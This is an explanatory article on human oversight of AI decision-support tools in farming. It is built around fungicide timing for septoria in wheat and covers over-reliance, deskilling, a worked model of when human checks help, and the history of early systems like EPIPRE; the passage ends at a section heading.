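# Keeping humans in the loop in AI-assisted farming decisions

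## How AI advice reaches a farm decision, and where a person can intervene

Farmers now use software to help them make many decisions, such as how much nitrogen to spread, when to irrigate, whether to spray a crop and when to call the vet. This kind of software, called a *decision support system*, turns farm data into a forecast, a diagnosis or a recommended action. Some newer machines also carry out the decision.

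Two arrangements keep a person involved. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect. Under *human supervision*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In both arrangements, the person is often someone other than the farmer, such as an agronomist, a government adviser or an employee of the company that supplies the software.

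### The systems in use in 2026

Prediction models have been around longest. They estimate something nobody can see yet, such as a yield or a disease outbreak. R4PDE's *Warning systems*, a chapter of an online textbook on plant disease, describes models ranging from if-then rules and fixed thresholds to simulations of a whole epidemic. In image diagnosis, a farmer uploads a photograph, for example of yellowing soybeans, and gets back possible causes, such as drought, a nutrient deficiency or a pest. Cameras on a sprayer do a narrower version of this when they distinguish crops from weeds.

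Chat services run on large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. *Automation or Augmentation?* (Hankins, Kim and Villacis, 2026) cites two American examples, ExtBot and the Utah PeachBot, which grew out of extension, the public advisory service for farmers. Agents combine several tasks. In AgriNews' *Extension Notebook* (2026), Dennis Bowman, a digital-agriculture specialist at University of Illinois Extension, gives the example of a system that checks weather, soil and equipment together before planting. Vendors use the word "agent" more loosely. The "AI Agent" in FoodOnline's *AGMRI AI Agent Now In Use For Field-Level Agronomic Decisions* (2026) answers questions about individual fields, which sounds closer to a chat service.

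Much of the everyday use of AI on farms is simpler than this. Morrison reported in *The first job AI found on farm?* (2026) that four large UK farms that share data across 7,500 hectares get the most immediate value from AI in sorting and combining their own records.

### One decision: whether to spray

A winter wheat grower in northern Europe, for example, must decide in May whether to spray against septoria tritici blotch, a fungal leaf disease. It is the most damaging leaf disease of British wheat and can halve the yield of a badly affected crop, according to *Septoria tritici in winter wheat*, a guide from AHDB, the UK's agricultural levy board. Rain splashes spores from the lower leaves onto the upper ones. A spore usually infects a new leaf within a day, but the leaf then shows no symptoms for 14 to 28 days. Fungicides can't eradicate the fungus once it is well into this symptomless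 period. A grower who waits for symptoms therefore sprays too late, but spraying every time sometimes wastes money because a dry month makes the protection unnecessary.

A prediction model is supposed to fill that gap. *Can Decision Support Systems Help Improve the Sustainable Use of Fungicides* (2022), a Kiel University study, compared three of them on two wheat varieties at three sites in northern Germany from 2019 to 2021. One system came from university research, one (ISIP) from a federal information service, and one (xarvio Field Manager) from the chemical company BASF. Some comparison plots received no fungicide, and others received four full sprays at fixed growth stages, whatever the weather. The three systems are simple by 2026 standards, which makes the steps easy to follow.

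**Choosing the goal.** A person has to decide whether the aim of spraying is the highest yield or the most profit. In the wheat variety RGT Reform, four fixed sprays gave 10.55 tonnes a hectare and the three systems averaged 10.43, so the fixed sprays suit a grower who wants the highest yield. But a grower who wants profit should still use the systems. Wheat would have had to sell for more than €55 per 100 kilograms before four sprays earned more than the university's model, and the European price has ranged from about €8 to €33 since 2000.

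**Supplying data.** All three systems use weather data and field observations, and a mistake in either carries through to every later step. ISIP takes weekly disease ratings from unsprayed plots around Germany. Xarvio's users enter location, variety, tillage and sowing date, and BASF recommends that they also enter the diseases they find each week. For weather data, a Danish septoria model can use either grid weather for a postcode or the farmer's own weather station, according to Aarhus University's *Risk models may reduce the use of fungicides against septoria*. Some data no longer has to be typed in. *Tellia raises $5m to make farm data capture as easy as a phone call* (Morrison, 2026) describes a voice assistant that turns farmers' and agronomists' calls into structured field records.

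**Checking the output.** The university's model registers a septoria infection when at least 3 millimetres of rain fall and the leaves then stay wet for 36 hours or more. It recommends spraying only if the disease has also passed a threshold on the plants themselves. ISIP marks a probable infection red, a possible one yellow and an improbable one green, and uses grey when the growth stage rules out spraying. Such a coarse scale suits disease forecasting, which Aarhus University's *control thresholds for diseases* calls "not a very precise discipline", with risk often assessed only as nil, low, moderate or high. A grower can check whether a published threshold has been met by reading a rain gauge and inspecting a few leaves. The Kiel researchers could find no detailed account of how xarvio processes its data, so its users can compare its results with the crop but cannot follow how it reached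 them.

A person can change the product, dose or day in a recommendation to spray. In AgNavigator's *Smart timing, not savings alone* (2026), the British agronomy firm Agrii gave an example from its own trial farm. Its staff combined a traffic-light risk model with a trap that uses microscopy and AI to identify airborne spores, then walked the field before deciding. In a dry spring, they cut the early fungicides. When yellow rust, a fungal disease, became active, they went back to a fairly conventional programme.

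The person who fills the tank and drives the sprayer is the last one who can stop the job if the wind has risen or the crop looks different from what the plan assumed.

**Judging the result.** The result is known at harvest, weeks later, and is hard to interpret. Agrii's trial area yielded 0.8 tonnes a hectare more than the farm's standard treatment, but the firm credits the gain to micronutrients, a product that stimulates the plant's defences, and variable-rate nitrogen, so the higher yield is very weak evidence of how well the disease model worked.

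The Kiel trials had a cleaner design, because only the fungicide timing differed between plots. The three systems used between 1.65 and 2.36 full doses, compared with four in the fixed programme, and the yield loss of about 1% was not statistically significant. However, the researchers inspected the plots every week, entered their findings into the systems, and followed the recommendations. A farmer who skips the inspections or distrusts a green signal may get quite different results.

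### Slow feedback, local variation, one chance a season

Septoria is a good example of what makes farming hard for both models and people. Growers who spray never see how the same field would have done unsprayed, unless they leave a strip untreated. The gain from full spraying in the Kiel trials ranged from 2% to 43% depending on site, year and variety, and in 4 of the 18 combinations it was not statistically significant. Across northern Europe, standard fungicide treatment loses money in one or two seasons out of ten, according to *Azole Use in Agriculture, Horticulture, and Wood Preservation*. A grower who always sprays and leaves no untreated strip will probably not recognise those seasons. The financial result is also a poor test of the grower's judgement, since a sensible spray can lose money and a careless one can make it. It is only in the financial sense that the weather after the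 decision always proves a fungicide programme right or wrong, as one British farmer observed in CPM's *soapbox the professionals*. Developers also struggle to judge their models' advice, because each field gives them only one harvest of evidence a year.

Conditions also differ from place to place. Bowman recalls an Illinois experiment with a nitrogen algorithm built for Oklahoma. It saved fertiliser but reduced the yield by 33 bushels an acre, a loss worth far more than the saving. Conditions can vary even within a district. Ethiopia's wheat-rust warning system issues a seven-day forecast for each district, but *Early warning and advisory can contribute to enhanced wheat stem and yellow rust management* (Euler, Blasch and colleagues, 2026) notes that yellow rust generally becomes more common with altitude and stem rust less common. Two farms at different altitudes in one district can therefore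 face different diseases under the same forecast.

Farmers also have little time to act. According to AHDB's *Fungicide programmes for wheat*, the top two leaves of a wheat plant contribute about 65% of the yield, so the most important spray is due as soon as the last of them, the flag leaf, has emerged. A grower who misses it has to wait a year to try again. In Euler and colleagues' survey of 520 Ethiopian farmers, about 23% of fungicide applications came before the crop had reached its susceptible stages.

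Wheat blast is a fungal disease that can destroy a whole crop, and a farmer who waits to confirm a forecast of it by eye will miss the best time to act. Krupnik, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *A weather-forecast driven early warning system for wheat blast disease* that infections are nearly invisible at first and that fungicides work best before symptoms appear.

### Four arrangements

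How much a system does by itself is partly a choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. They describe five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four arrangements are enough for farm decisions.

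| Arrangement | What the system does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informs | Shows a risk or a range of outcomes | Works out what to do | No action |
| Recommends | Names an action | Follows, changes or ignores it | No action |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the action and waits | Approves, edits or refuses | No action |
| Acts under supervision | Acts | Watches and can stop it | The action goes ahead |

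An Australian septoria app belongs in the first row. Two state agriculture departments developed it, according to Grain Central's *Septoria tritici app available ahead of webinar* (2026). One of them, DPIRD in Western Australia, says it gives the best, worst and most likely financial return from spraying and leaves the choice to the grower. The German systems make recommendations. A drone that plans its route over an orchard and waits for the operator's go-ahead would be acting after approval. John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras to find weeds and cuts herbicide use by 58% in the figures Hankins and colleagues cite. It acts under supervision, since no driver could approve each burst from each nozzle.

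The last column of the table matters most when people are busy. In the table's first three rows, a grower who isn't paying attention misses a spray that the crop may have needed, while in the fourth, the grower fails to stop a wrong action.

Real systems can fit more than one row of the table. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) describes a nitrogen planner for wheat in which a language model reschedules applications around the constraints a grower reports. A fixed rule keeps the season's total from rising above the original recommendation, and an agronomist reviews each change before the grower receives it. The agronomist approves only the advice, and the grower still decides whether to spread the fertiliser, so two people with different things at stake check each change.

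### Who does the checking

The person who checks the AI's advice may be the farmer, a paid adviser, an extension officer (a public or non-profit adviser, usually responsible for many small farms), an agronomist who works for the vendor, or a hired machine operator. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request. On a farm, one person may make the request, another may approve the answer, and a third may depend on the resulting harvest.

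In many places, farmers normally get advice through intermediaries. Of the Ethiopian farmers surveyed, 73% had received rust information, and 94% of those got it from an extension officer. The wheat blast service in Bangladesh registered 8,576 extension officers and farmers' group leaders, who interpret the advisories and pass them on. In southern Brazil, alerts go to 1,000 field agronomists and directly to about 5,000 farmers. In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) puts extension officers between a language model and the farmer. Richer farmers also rely on intermediaries. In *Growers’ perceptions and attitudes towards fungicide resistance extension services*, 108 of the 128 growers who answered a question about fungicide resistance named agronomists as their main source, and 31 had no other source.

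Some of these advisers also sell products to farmers. Most farmers surveyed for *Rice Farmers' Knowledge of the Risks of Pesticide Use in Bangladesh* preferred to get pesticide advice from pesticide dealers. Companies are now supplying AI tools to sellers. *Can AI help agricultural sales reps earn farmers’ trust?* (Holmes, 2026) profiles a French start-up that gives distributors' sales representatives tailored recommendations, and AgWired's *Syngenta Making AI Part of Farmer Solutions* (2026) covers a pesticide maker's partnership to supply AI crop tools to retailers across the American Midwest.

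The people who could check AI advice differ in what they stand to lose or gain, what they know, and what they can change. The farmer is the first to bear the loss of a crop, even if a contract or court later shifts that loss to someone else. A sales representative may earn more when the advice is to spray. An extension officer may have no stake in the decision but cannot inspect every field. The vendor's agronomist understands the software but may never have seen the farm, while the hired operator sees the crop up close but may lack the authority to change the plan. The farmer writing in CPM responds to the worry about salesmen by arguing that commercial ties are a fact of business, that a grower who distrusts an agronomist can find another, and that nobody forces anyone to spray. That is a fair answer for a grower who can tell good advice from bad, but a weaker one for a grower whose agronomist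 is the only source of advice.

### How reliance goes wrong

*Over-reliance* is following a wrong recommendation when one's own judgement could have caught the error. Suppose the septoria signal is green because the nearest weather station stayed dry, but the grower remembers that a storm soaked this field for two days. Deciding not to spray because of the signal would be over-reliance. If the grower had no way of knowing about the storm, the model would still be wrong, but following it would not be over-reliance.

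*Under-reliance* is rejecting a correct recommendation. For example, a grower might spray because the neighbours are spraying, even though the signal is green and the risk really is low.

An *override* is any decision to do something other than what the system recommends, and it can be wise or foolish. A grower who sees a red signal in a drought may skip a late spray because the leaves will die from lack of water before they can fill the grain. In Agrii's trial, keeping the upper leaves green late in a dry season brought no yield benefit. Counting overrides therefore measures very little. A checker who accepts nearly every recommendation may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking the recommendations.

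*Deskilling* takes longer to show. Farmers keep learning from their own fields, from each other and from instruction, a process called *skilling*. Deskilling weakens this process until they can no longer judge practices and advice for themselves. For example, AHDB recommends dissecting a few plants before an important spray to be sure which leaf has emerged. A grower who gets a growth stage and a colour by phone has less reason to do this, and after enough seasons may not be able to. The grower would then lose a way of checking the system, as well as the skill needed for the weekly field observations that all three German systems call for.

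## When a human check helps, and how the ability to check can be lost

Adding a human check to a good system can easily make decisions worse. A short calculation shows when this happens, under some simplifying assumptions.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

In the septoria example, suppose the system recommends either spraying or not spraying and is right with probability *p*. The grower rejects wrong advice with probability *s* and correct advice with probability *f*.

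With only two options, a grower who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right decision, and a grower who rejects right advice ends up with the wrong one. So the final decision is right if the system was right and the grower accepted its advice, or if the system was wrong and the grower rejected it:

accuracy with the check = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

Without the check, accuracy is just *p*. Subtracting *p* from the formula shows that the check improves accuracy only if

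(1 − *p*)*s* > *pf*

The left side is the share of decisions in which the grower catches an error, and the right side is the share in which the grower wrongly overrides good advice.

Suppose the system is right 85% of the time (*p* = 0.85), and the grower rejects half of the wrong advice (*s* = 0.5) and 5% of the right advice (*f* = 0.05). In 400 decisions, the system makes 60 errors. The grower catches 30 of them but wrongly rejects 17 good recommendations, so accuracy rises from 85% to 88.25%.

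If the same grower uses a system that is right 95% of the time, there are only 20 errors in 400 decisions. The grower catches 10 of them but spoils 19 good recommendations, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.75%. The grower checks as well as before, but there are fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations to spoil. With these rates, checking improves accuracy only if the system is right less than about 91% of the time.

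However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and farmers should give more weight to the mistakes that do more harm. Suppose that following wrong advice causes a loss of 10 units and rejecting right advice causes a loss of 1. Without a check, the better system has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per decision. With the check, the expected loss is 0.25 from the errors the grower misses plus 0.0475 from the good advice the grower rejects, or 0.2975. The check lowers the expected loss even though it makes the grower wrong more often.

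That 10-to-1 ratio suits a green ("don't spray") signal, because following a wrong one can cost a large part of the crop, while ignoring a right one costs an unneeded spray. For a red ("spray") signal, the costs are reversed. If following a wrong red signal costs 1 and rejecting a right one costs 10, the same check raises the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.5. So this grower should be much more willing to overrule a green signal than a red one. A grower who sprays despite several green signals may make many errors and still be acting sensibly, at least if we ignore costs to others, such as fungicide resistance.

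The consequences also depend on who does the checking. An agronomist who takes the blame for a diseased crop but doesn't pay for the fungicide has a reason to reject more green signals than the farmer would want.

What if the grower gets out of practice? The table keeps *f* at 0.05 and lets *s* fall.

| Share of wrong advice the grower rejects (*s*) | Accuracy, *p* = 0.85 | Accuracy, *p* = 0.95 | Expected loss, *p* = 0.95, costs 10 to 1 |
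| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8825 | 0.9275 | 0.2975 |
| 0.3 | 0.8525 | 0.9175 | 0.3975 |
| 0.1 | 0.8225 | 0.9075 | 0.4975 |
| 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.905 | 0.5225 |

With the weaker system, the check stops improving accuracy once *s* drops below about 0.28. With the better system and unequal costs, it remains worthwhile until *s* is just under 0.1, so high stakes can justify even a fairly poor checker. In the last row, the grower rejects right and wrong advice equally often, which amounts to overriding at random and is worse than no check in every column. A grower who has lost the skill and stopped overriding does less damage than one who still overrides with confidence, since the result is then the system's own.

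The model is simplified. Many farm decisions have more than two options, and a farmer who rightly rejects a nitrogen rate still has to find a better one. The formula also omits the time that checking takes. It treats *s* and *f* as fixed, but a grower may catch obvious errors easily and never catch subtle ones, or may become less careful as the system improves. Because *p* differs from farm to farm, a vendor's average accuracy may be a poor guide to the system's accuracy on a farm in a wet valley.

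### Seven tests on doctors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the inequality above without assuming fixed rates. They sort decisions by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person alone, and the person never abandons an answer on which the two agree. They prove that the pair is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the person's overrides correct errors more often than they create them.

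They then applied their conditions to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and gave a final answer. The final answers were better than both the clinicians' own diagnoses and the AI's in only three studies.

Two of the studies show that catching an AI's errors isn't enough if people also reject too many of its right answers. In one, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI. The published counts imply that they rejected 66% of its wrong answers but also 20% of its right ones, and accuracy fell from the AI's 80% to 77%. In the other, 21 endoscopists judged videos of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. They rejected fewer of its wrong answers, 42%, but only 5% of its right ones, and accuracy rose from the AI's 73% to 80%.

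Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts don't fit this explanation very well. Most of the damage in those studies came from clinicians relying too little on the AI. When they started with the wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time. Clinicians who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept theirs 85% to 91% of the time.

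Farmers may be worse at catching errors than these clinicians were, because farmers often see the recommendation before forming a view. The studies suggest that writing down one's own judgement first is an easy precaution. They can't show whether people keep their ability to judge after years of using a tool.

A person is most likely to help when they know a fact that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, because a formula that predicts someone's habits won't account for the person having just broken a leg. The storm that missed the weather station but soaked the wheat is a farming example. An agronomist in an office would have no chance of catching that error.

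### Automation and the loss of practice

The best-known reason to expect *s* to fall comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. This leaves the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes them worse at both tasks.

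An operator who takes over needs skills that fade without use. After months of watching, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced, yet has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than normal. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. They develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because trainees who haven't practised have nothing to connect the theory to.

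Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could effectively monitor a display where very little happened for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem arises when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator can hardly verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

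*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, as a solution that increases the problem. In the formula, raising *p* lowers *s*. A grower who makes four spray decisions a year with a 95%-accurate system will get a wrong recommendation about once every five years, and may not recognise it because the harvest is hard to interpret. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

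The loss may also take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who were former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. By the same reasoning, a disease model may look safe for a decade because the growers who check it learned to judge wheat without it. A short trial with experienced growers would be weak evidence of how well their successors could check the model.

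Some of this applies to farming better than the rest. An operator at an industrial plant may have seconds to react, while a grower with a doubtful disease signal usually has time to walk the field or phone an agronomist. The half-hour limit on attention matters for someone supervising a driverless tractor, but hardly matters for someone who reads a forecast once a week. The argument about knowledge, however, may be even stronger on a farm, where feedback takes months.

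Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. An irrigation controller that responds to dry soil by watering for longer could hide a leaking pipe this way.

One of Bainbridge's remedies was to give operators a short period of manual control in every shift. Similarly, a grower could judge one field each season without the system and compare the answers afterwards. Another remedy was to make the computer decide by methods that a person can follow, even if they are less efficient. The university septoria model comes close to this because its rules for rain and leaf wetness are published. Bainbridge also recognized that more checking can make performance worse, and cited a 1980 study in which operators did worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

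The paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements of its own. Researchers have since measured a loss of skill among doctors who worked with AI, but the mechanism still needs testing on farms.

### Learning from fields, neighbours and outsiders

A tool could also weaken a whole community's judgement, which Bainbridge's account of the single operator doesn't cover. *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* (2007), by the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, develops a theory of this from fieldwork with Indian cotton farmers. Stone defines skilling as developing the ability to perform with a technology under variable conditions. For example, a farmer who knows that a fungicide works still has to adapt its use to each year's weather, labour and cash.

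Stone distinguishes three sources of learning in *Towards a General Theory of Agricultural Knowledge Production* (2016). *Environmental learning* means observing what works in your own fields or a neighbour's. *Social learning* means copying people because they are respected or because many others do the same. *Didactic learning* comes from outsiders such as extension officers, seed companies and charities. Social learning is useful because nobody could work out how to farm a field from scratch, and what farmers copy often rests on someone's earlier observations. It goes wrong when observation becomes too difficult or unreliable and farmers mostly copy each other.

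This makes deskilling on a farm different from deskilling in a factory. A fast-food worker doesn't need to know how to cook because the employer has redesigned the job, but a farmer who can no longer judge seeds or sprays still has to choose them.

Stone names three obstacles to skilling: technology with inconsistent effects, technology that farmers can't reliably recognise, and change that comes faster than they can learn. He was writing about products such as seeds and insecticides, but AI advice could cause all three problems. A model may do well in one season and badly in the next. If the vendor updates it over the winter, the same green signal can mean something different in spring, and a grower who had learned when to doubt the signal must learn again without knowing that its meaning has changed.

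*Surveillance agriculture and peasant autonomy* (Stone, 2022) extends the theory to digital tools and ranks them by how much of the decision they take over. Weather reports and market prices take over the least, followed by tools that connect farmers with each other. Next come services that answer a farmer's question, such as PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses crop diseases in Tanzania and Kenya. Services that send unrequested advice take over more, and driverless tractors take over the most. Stone uses the term *surveillance agriculture* for tools that take over decisions by using a flow of data from individual farms.

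Stone expects these tools to damage farmers' learning in two ways. Farmers who follow an opaque algorithm's instructions have less room to experiment, and tailored advice is hard for others to copy. If an app tells a farmer to spray on Tuesday because of her variety, sowing date and soil, her neighbour has little reason to spray on Tuesday too. The most successful farmers would probably join first, and the others could then follow their example only by buying the service.

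He also objects to treating autonomy as each farmer's freedom to decide alone. Rice farmers in the Philippines, for instance, coordinate their insecticide spraying so that the insects don't move to a neighbor's field. Even if each farmer personally approved every recommendation, the group could still lose its ability to coordinate.

Stone calls his argument speculative. He limits it mainly to peasant farmers, by which he means smallholders who rely largely on labour and control some of their own resources. He thinks digital tools probably pose no new threat to the autonomy of industrialised farmers, many of whom have bought decisions from others for decades. He also accepts that some tools may improve local learning.

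One of his examples shows how hard it is to tell when a tool has taken over a decision. He counts Ama Krushi, a service in the Indian state of Odisha that sent up to 24 messages a week to 1.3 million farmers, among the more decision-taking technologies. But farmers could ignore the messages, so whether the service took over their decisions depends on what they did with the advice, and finding that out requires observing them.

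### Narrowed options and misplaced trust

Being able to refuse advice gives farmers only partial control, because somebody also decides which options they see. *Configuring the digital farmer* (Brooks, 2021) examines platforms that bundle farm products, information and financial services from partner companies. The platforms use *nudges*, which make one choice easier or more noticeable while leaving the others available. Brooks expects the narrower range of options to make it harder for farmers to develop skills and to weaken the ties through which they help each other. The paper relies on policy and project documents and academic commentary, so it is better evidence of what the designers intend than of what happens to farmers.

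The formula misses this problem because it assumes that one of the two options is right. A farmer who chooses well between two of a platform's partner products may never see a cheaper third. An adviser can conscientiously check every message on such a platform without asking why it offers so few products. Writing about AI outside farming, Ji (2026) makes the related point in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually studies the professional who operates a system and pays less attention to the person who has to live with the decision.

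Nudges can also change how farmers check, because a successful nudge makes them reject less advice, both good and bad. If it halves both *s* and *f* in the earlier cases, accuracy falls from 0.8825 to about 0.866 with the weaker system and rises from 0.9275 to about 0.939 with the better one. So persuading farmers to comply helps when their overrides were doing more harm than good, and hurts otherwise. Some promoters of these tools, Stone notes, treat a farmer's refusal as a behavioural bias, which assumes that the refusal was a mistake.

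Sparrow, Howard and Degeling (2021), in *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, ask what a farmer should do when a usually reliable system contradicts the farmer's own considered judgement. They point out that nobody may understand why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer, so people can have accidents by trusting it too much or too little. It may also be unclear who is responsible for an accident. If an AI-controlled drone contaminates a neighbouring organic farm with pesticide, the blame could fall on the farmer, the designers, the suppliers of the training data, or nobody.

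They also expect farm work to change. AI may turn farmers into office managers who deal with data more than with land and animals, and may leave farm workers with a larger share of unskilled jobs. That would remove some of the everyday contact that teaches people what a healthy crop or a sick cow looks like.

They expect the first big markets for these tools to be the United States, Europe and perhaps China, and the data to come mostly from industrial farms. That bias in the data would lead the tools to make more errors on small farms elsewhere, so a local person checking them would have more to catch. Those are often the farms where Stone thinks the most local learning could be lost.

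### The case for handing decisions over

Farmers have always delegated decisions. They hire vets, follow their parents' habits and ask agronomists what to spray. A grower who leaves decisions about septoria to a disease model may be no less skilled than one who leaves them to an agronomist, and may get more consistent advice. Nobody can be expert in plant disease, machinery, tax and cattle at once. On this view, a farm needs only someone competent to make each decision.

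Attention is also scarce. In AgNavigator's *Upskilling workers ‘essential’ to realise benefits of AI-driven farming, report says* (2025), some interviewees said that as much as 90% of the data from combine harvesters goes unused. The article leaves open whether farmers don't need the data or don't understand it, but either explanation suggests that asking them to check more won't achieve much by itself. Verifying a disease signal that is nearly always right also takes time that a farmer could spend on a lame animal. When mistakes in either direction do about the same harm and the system is very good, the formula favours leaving it alone, even before the time spent checking is counted.

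Farmers' own judgment also varies, so AI advice shouldn't be compared with a farmer who always judges well. The same article reports that the top quarter of farms are 1.8 times as efficient as the bottom quarter, and attributes the gap to knowledge and skill. If a tool passes on even part of what the best farmers know, the farmers at the bottom could gain a lot. Sparrow and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on dangers, say that failing to secure AI's benefits should also count as a risk.

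Finally, growers can learn from the advice they receive. A grower who sees a red signal after every long wet spell, and then finds disease in an untreated strip, may learn to connect wet spells with disease and eventually need the signal less. In *Special issue*, Glover and Sumberg (2025) introduce a set of papers on agricultural deskilling and conclude that new technology brings skilling and reskilling as well as loss of skill. One contributor, Thomas Daum, describes skill as spread across a network of people and devices, in which case the test is whether farmers have more or less power in the network as a whole.

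The delegation argument is strong for routine decisions, but it is incomplete. A farmer who delegates to an agronomist can ask questions, compare the agronomist with others, and watch how someone experienced inspects a crop. A coloured signal on a phone allows none of this unless the designers build it in. Delegation also works only while somebody can tell when the delegate is failing. If the agronomist and the grower use the same model, both may lose practice.

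The argument that these tools can teach growers depends heavily on how the tools are designed. A tool that reports the rainfall, the threshold and the uncertainty gives a grower something to learn from. But longer explanations don't always help. Campagner and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can make people defer more to the tool. They would rather it show how reliable a particular answer is, or offer alternative answers to consider.

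### What would settle the argument

The two sides disagree about things that researchers could observe.

| Observation | If the tools deskill farmers | If the tools free or teach farmers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement with the tool switched off, after several seasons | Worse than that of similar farmers who never used it | As good or better, if the tool teaches |
| Errors caught (*s*) | Fall with years of use, and are lowest among new farmers | Hold steady while *f* falls |
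| Field inspections and small trials | Decline across the farm | Decline for routine decisions and increase elsewhere |
| Learning between neighbours | Farmers compare results less and copy more | Farmers discuss the advice and test it together |

If farmers judge worse with the tool switched off, the teaching argument is wrong about that tool, but the delegation argument may still hold. Its defenders would have to show that the farm does better overall, including in the years when the tool fails, and that the farmer can still reach someone who would notice the failure.

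Rising sales and good yields while a tool is working are popular measures, but both are compatible with either side. A vendor will see repeat purchases as proof that farmers benefit, while Stone suggests that a growing need for such services is better seen as deskilling.

To measure *s*, researchers need recommendations that they know to be wrong. Adding errors to live advice could cause farmers to lose crops, and Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Researchers could more safely show growers the weather, photographs and advice from a past season in which untreated plots showed the right answer, and include some cases in which the system was wrong.

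To test Stone's theory, researchers would also have to choose whole villages at random. If only some farmers in a village received the tool, their neighbours might stop learning from them too, and a comparison between the two groups would miss the loss Stone predicts.

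## What earlier farm technologies did to farmers' judgement

Farmers have been getting advice from computers since the 1970s, and the histories of the first systems cover ten years or more, longer than most farmers have used AI tools. Other researchers have spent decades studying how new seeds affect what farmers know. The two sets of findings seem at first to conflict. Many users of the early software learned its rules and then stopped needing it, while many buyers of new seeds learned very little about what they were planting.

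### Computer advice on cotton pests and wheat diseases

SIRATAC was an online system for controlling insects in irrigated Australian cotton. It based its recommendations on samples that users took in each block, according to *Economic Optimisation in SIRATAC*. The advice depended on a threshold, the level of pests at which spraying becomes worthwhile. Early in the season, users could keep the threshold fixed or let it rise when the crop was running early and the extra insects would not reduce the yield. *SIRATAC PEST MANAGEMENT TRIALS* (1988) reported that the flexible option normally saved one or two sprays, but that most growers didn't use it.

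These growers accepted a computer's advice but turned down a less cautious version of it. Caution makes sense when a missed pest costs far more than an unnecessary spray, and that seems a likelier explanation for their choice than distrust of computers.

SIRATAC Ltd sold the service during the 1980s. The industry was worried enough about take-up that researchers questioned users, non-users and past users for *An investigation of SIRATAC's role in the Australian Cotton Industry* (1987). By 1988, about a quarter of the industry was using SIRATAC and 35% had used it at some time, so roughly three in ten of those who had tried it had stopped. The company went into liquidation in mid-1989, and the developers abandoned a replacement system early the next year. But a new group of users kept the old system running for two more seasons, which suggests they did not distrust it. Researchers also kept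 developing cotton software, and *SIRATAC and CottonLOGIC* (2002) reviews three generations of it over two decades.

EPIPRE, a Dutch system for wheat, is better documented. R. A. Daamen, a Dutch plant-protection researcher, described its history in the Danish Institute of Plant and Soil Science's *Proceedings of the workshop on Computer-based Plant Protection Advisory Systems* (1991). Yellow rust was widespread in Dutch wheat in 1975 and 1977, and an effective fungicide went on sale in 1978. EPIPRE began that year, to advise farmers on whether spraying against the rust would pay.

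A farmer crossed the field diagonally, stopped at 20 places, and counted the rusty leaves along half a metre of row at each. The system then estimated the damage:

share of yield lost = exp(*Q* × *N*) − 1

Here *N* is the total number of rusty leaves, and *Q* depends on the wheat variety and on whether the farmer had given the crop extra nitrogen. Suppose a farmer who expects 7 tonnes a hectare finds 20 rusty leaves. For a susceptible variety with extra nitrogen, *Q* is 0.002 and the expected loss is about 4%, or 286 kilograms a hectare. For a resistant variety without extra nitrogen, *Q* is 0.00035 and the loss is about 0.7%, or 49 kilograms. EPIPRE recommended spraying if the loss was worth more than the chemical, the labour, the machinery and the wheat that the tractor would crush. If these costs equalled the value of 200 kilograms of wheat, only the farmer with the susceptible variety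 should spray. If spraying was not yet worthwhile, the farmer counted again 10 to 20 days later.

Most farmers soon switched to varieties that resisted yellow rust, which made the original advice redundant. The team extended the advice to other diseases and aphids, and began listing the expected damage from each next to the cost of treatment. Farmers still inspected their crops themselves, using simple tricks. For example, rust spores colour a finger yellow or brown, and a fingernail will scrape off mildew.

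The number of fields in the EPIPRE scheme rose from 411 in 1978 to 1,380 in 1983, then fell to 306 by 1989. In 1990, the organisers restricted it to farmers in a single project, with 50 fields. By 1991, Dutch farmers could no longer get EPIPRE, and its developers were building the model into a general system for cereals.

### Why farmers left

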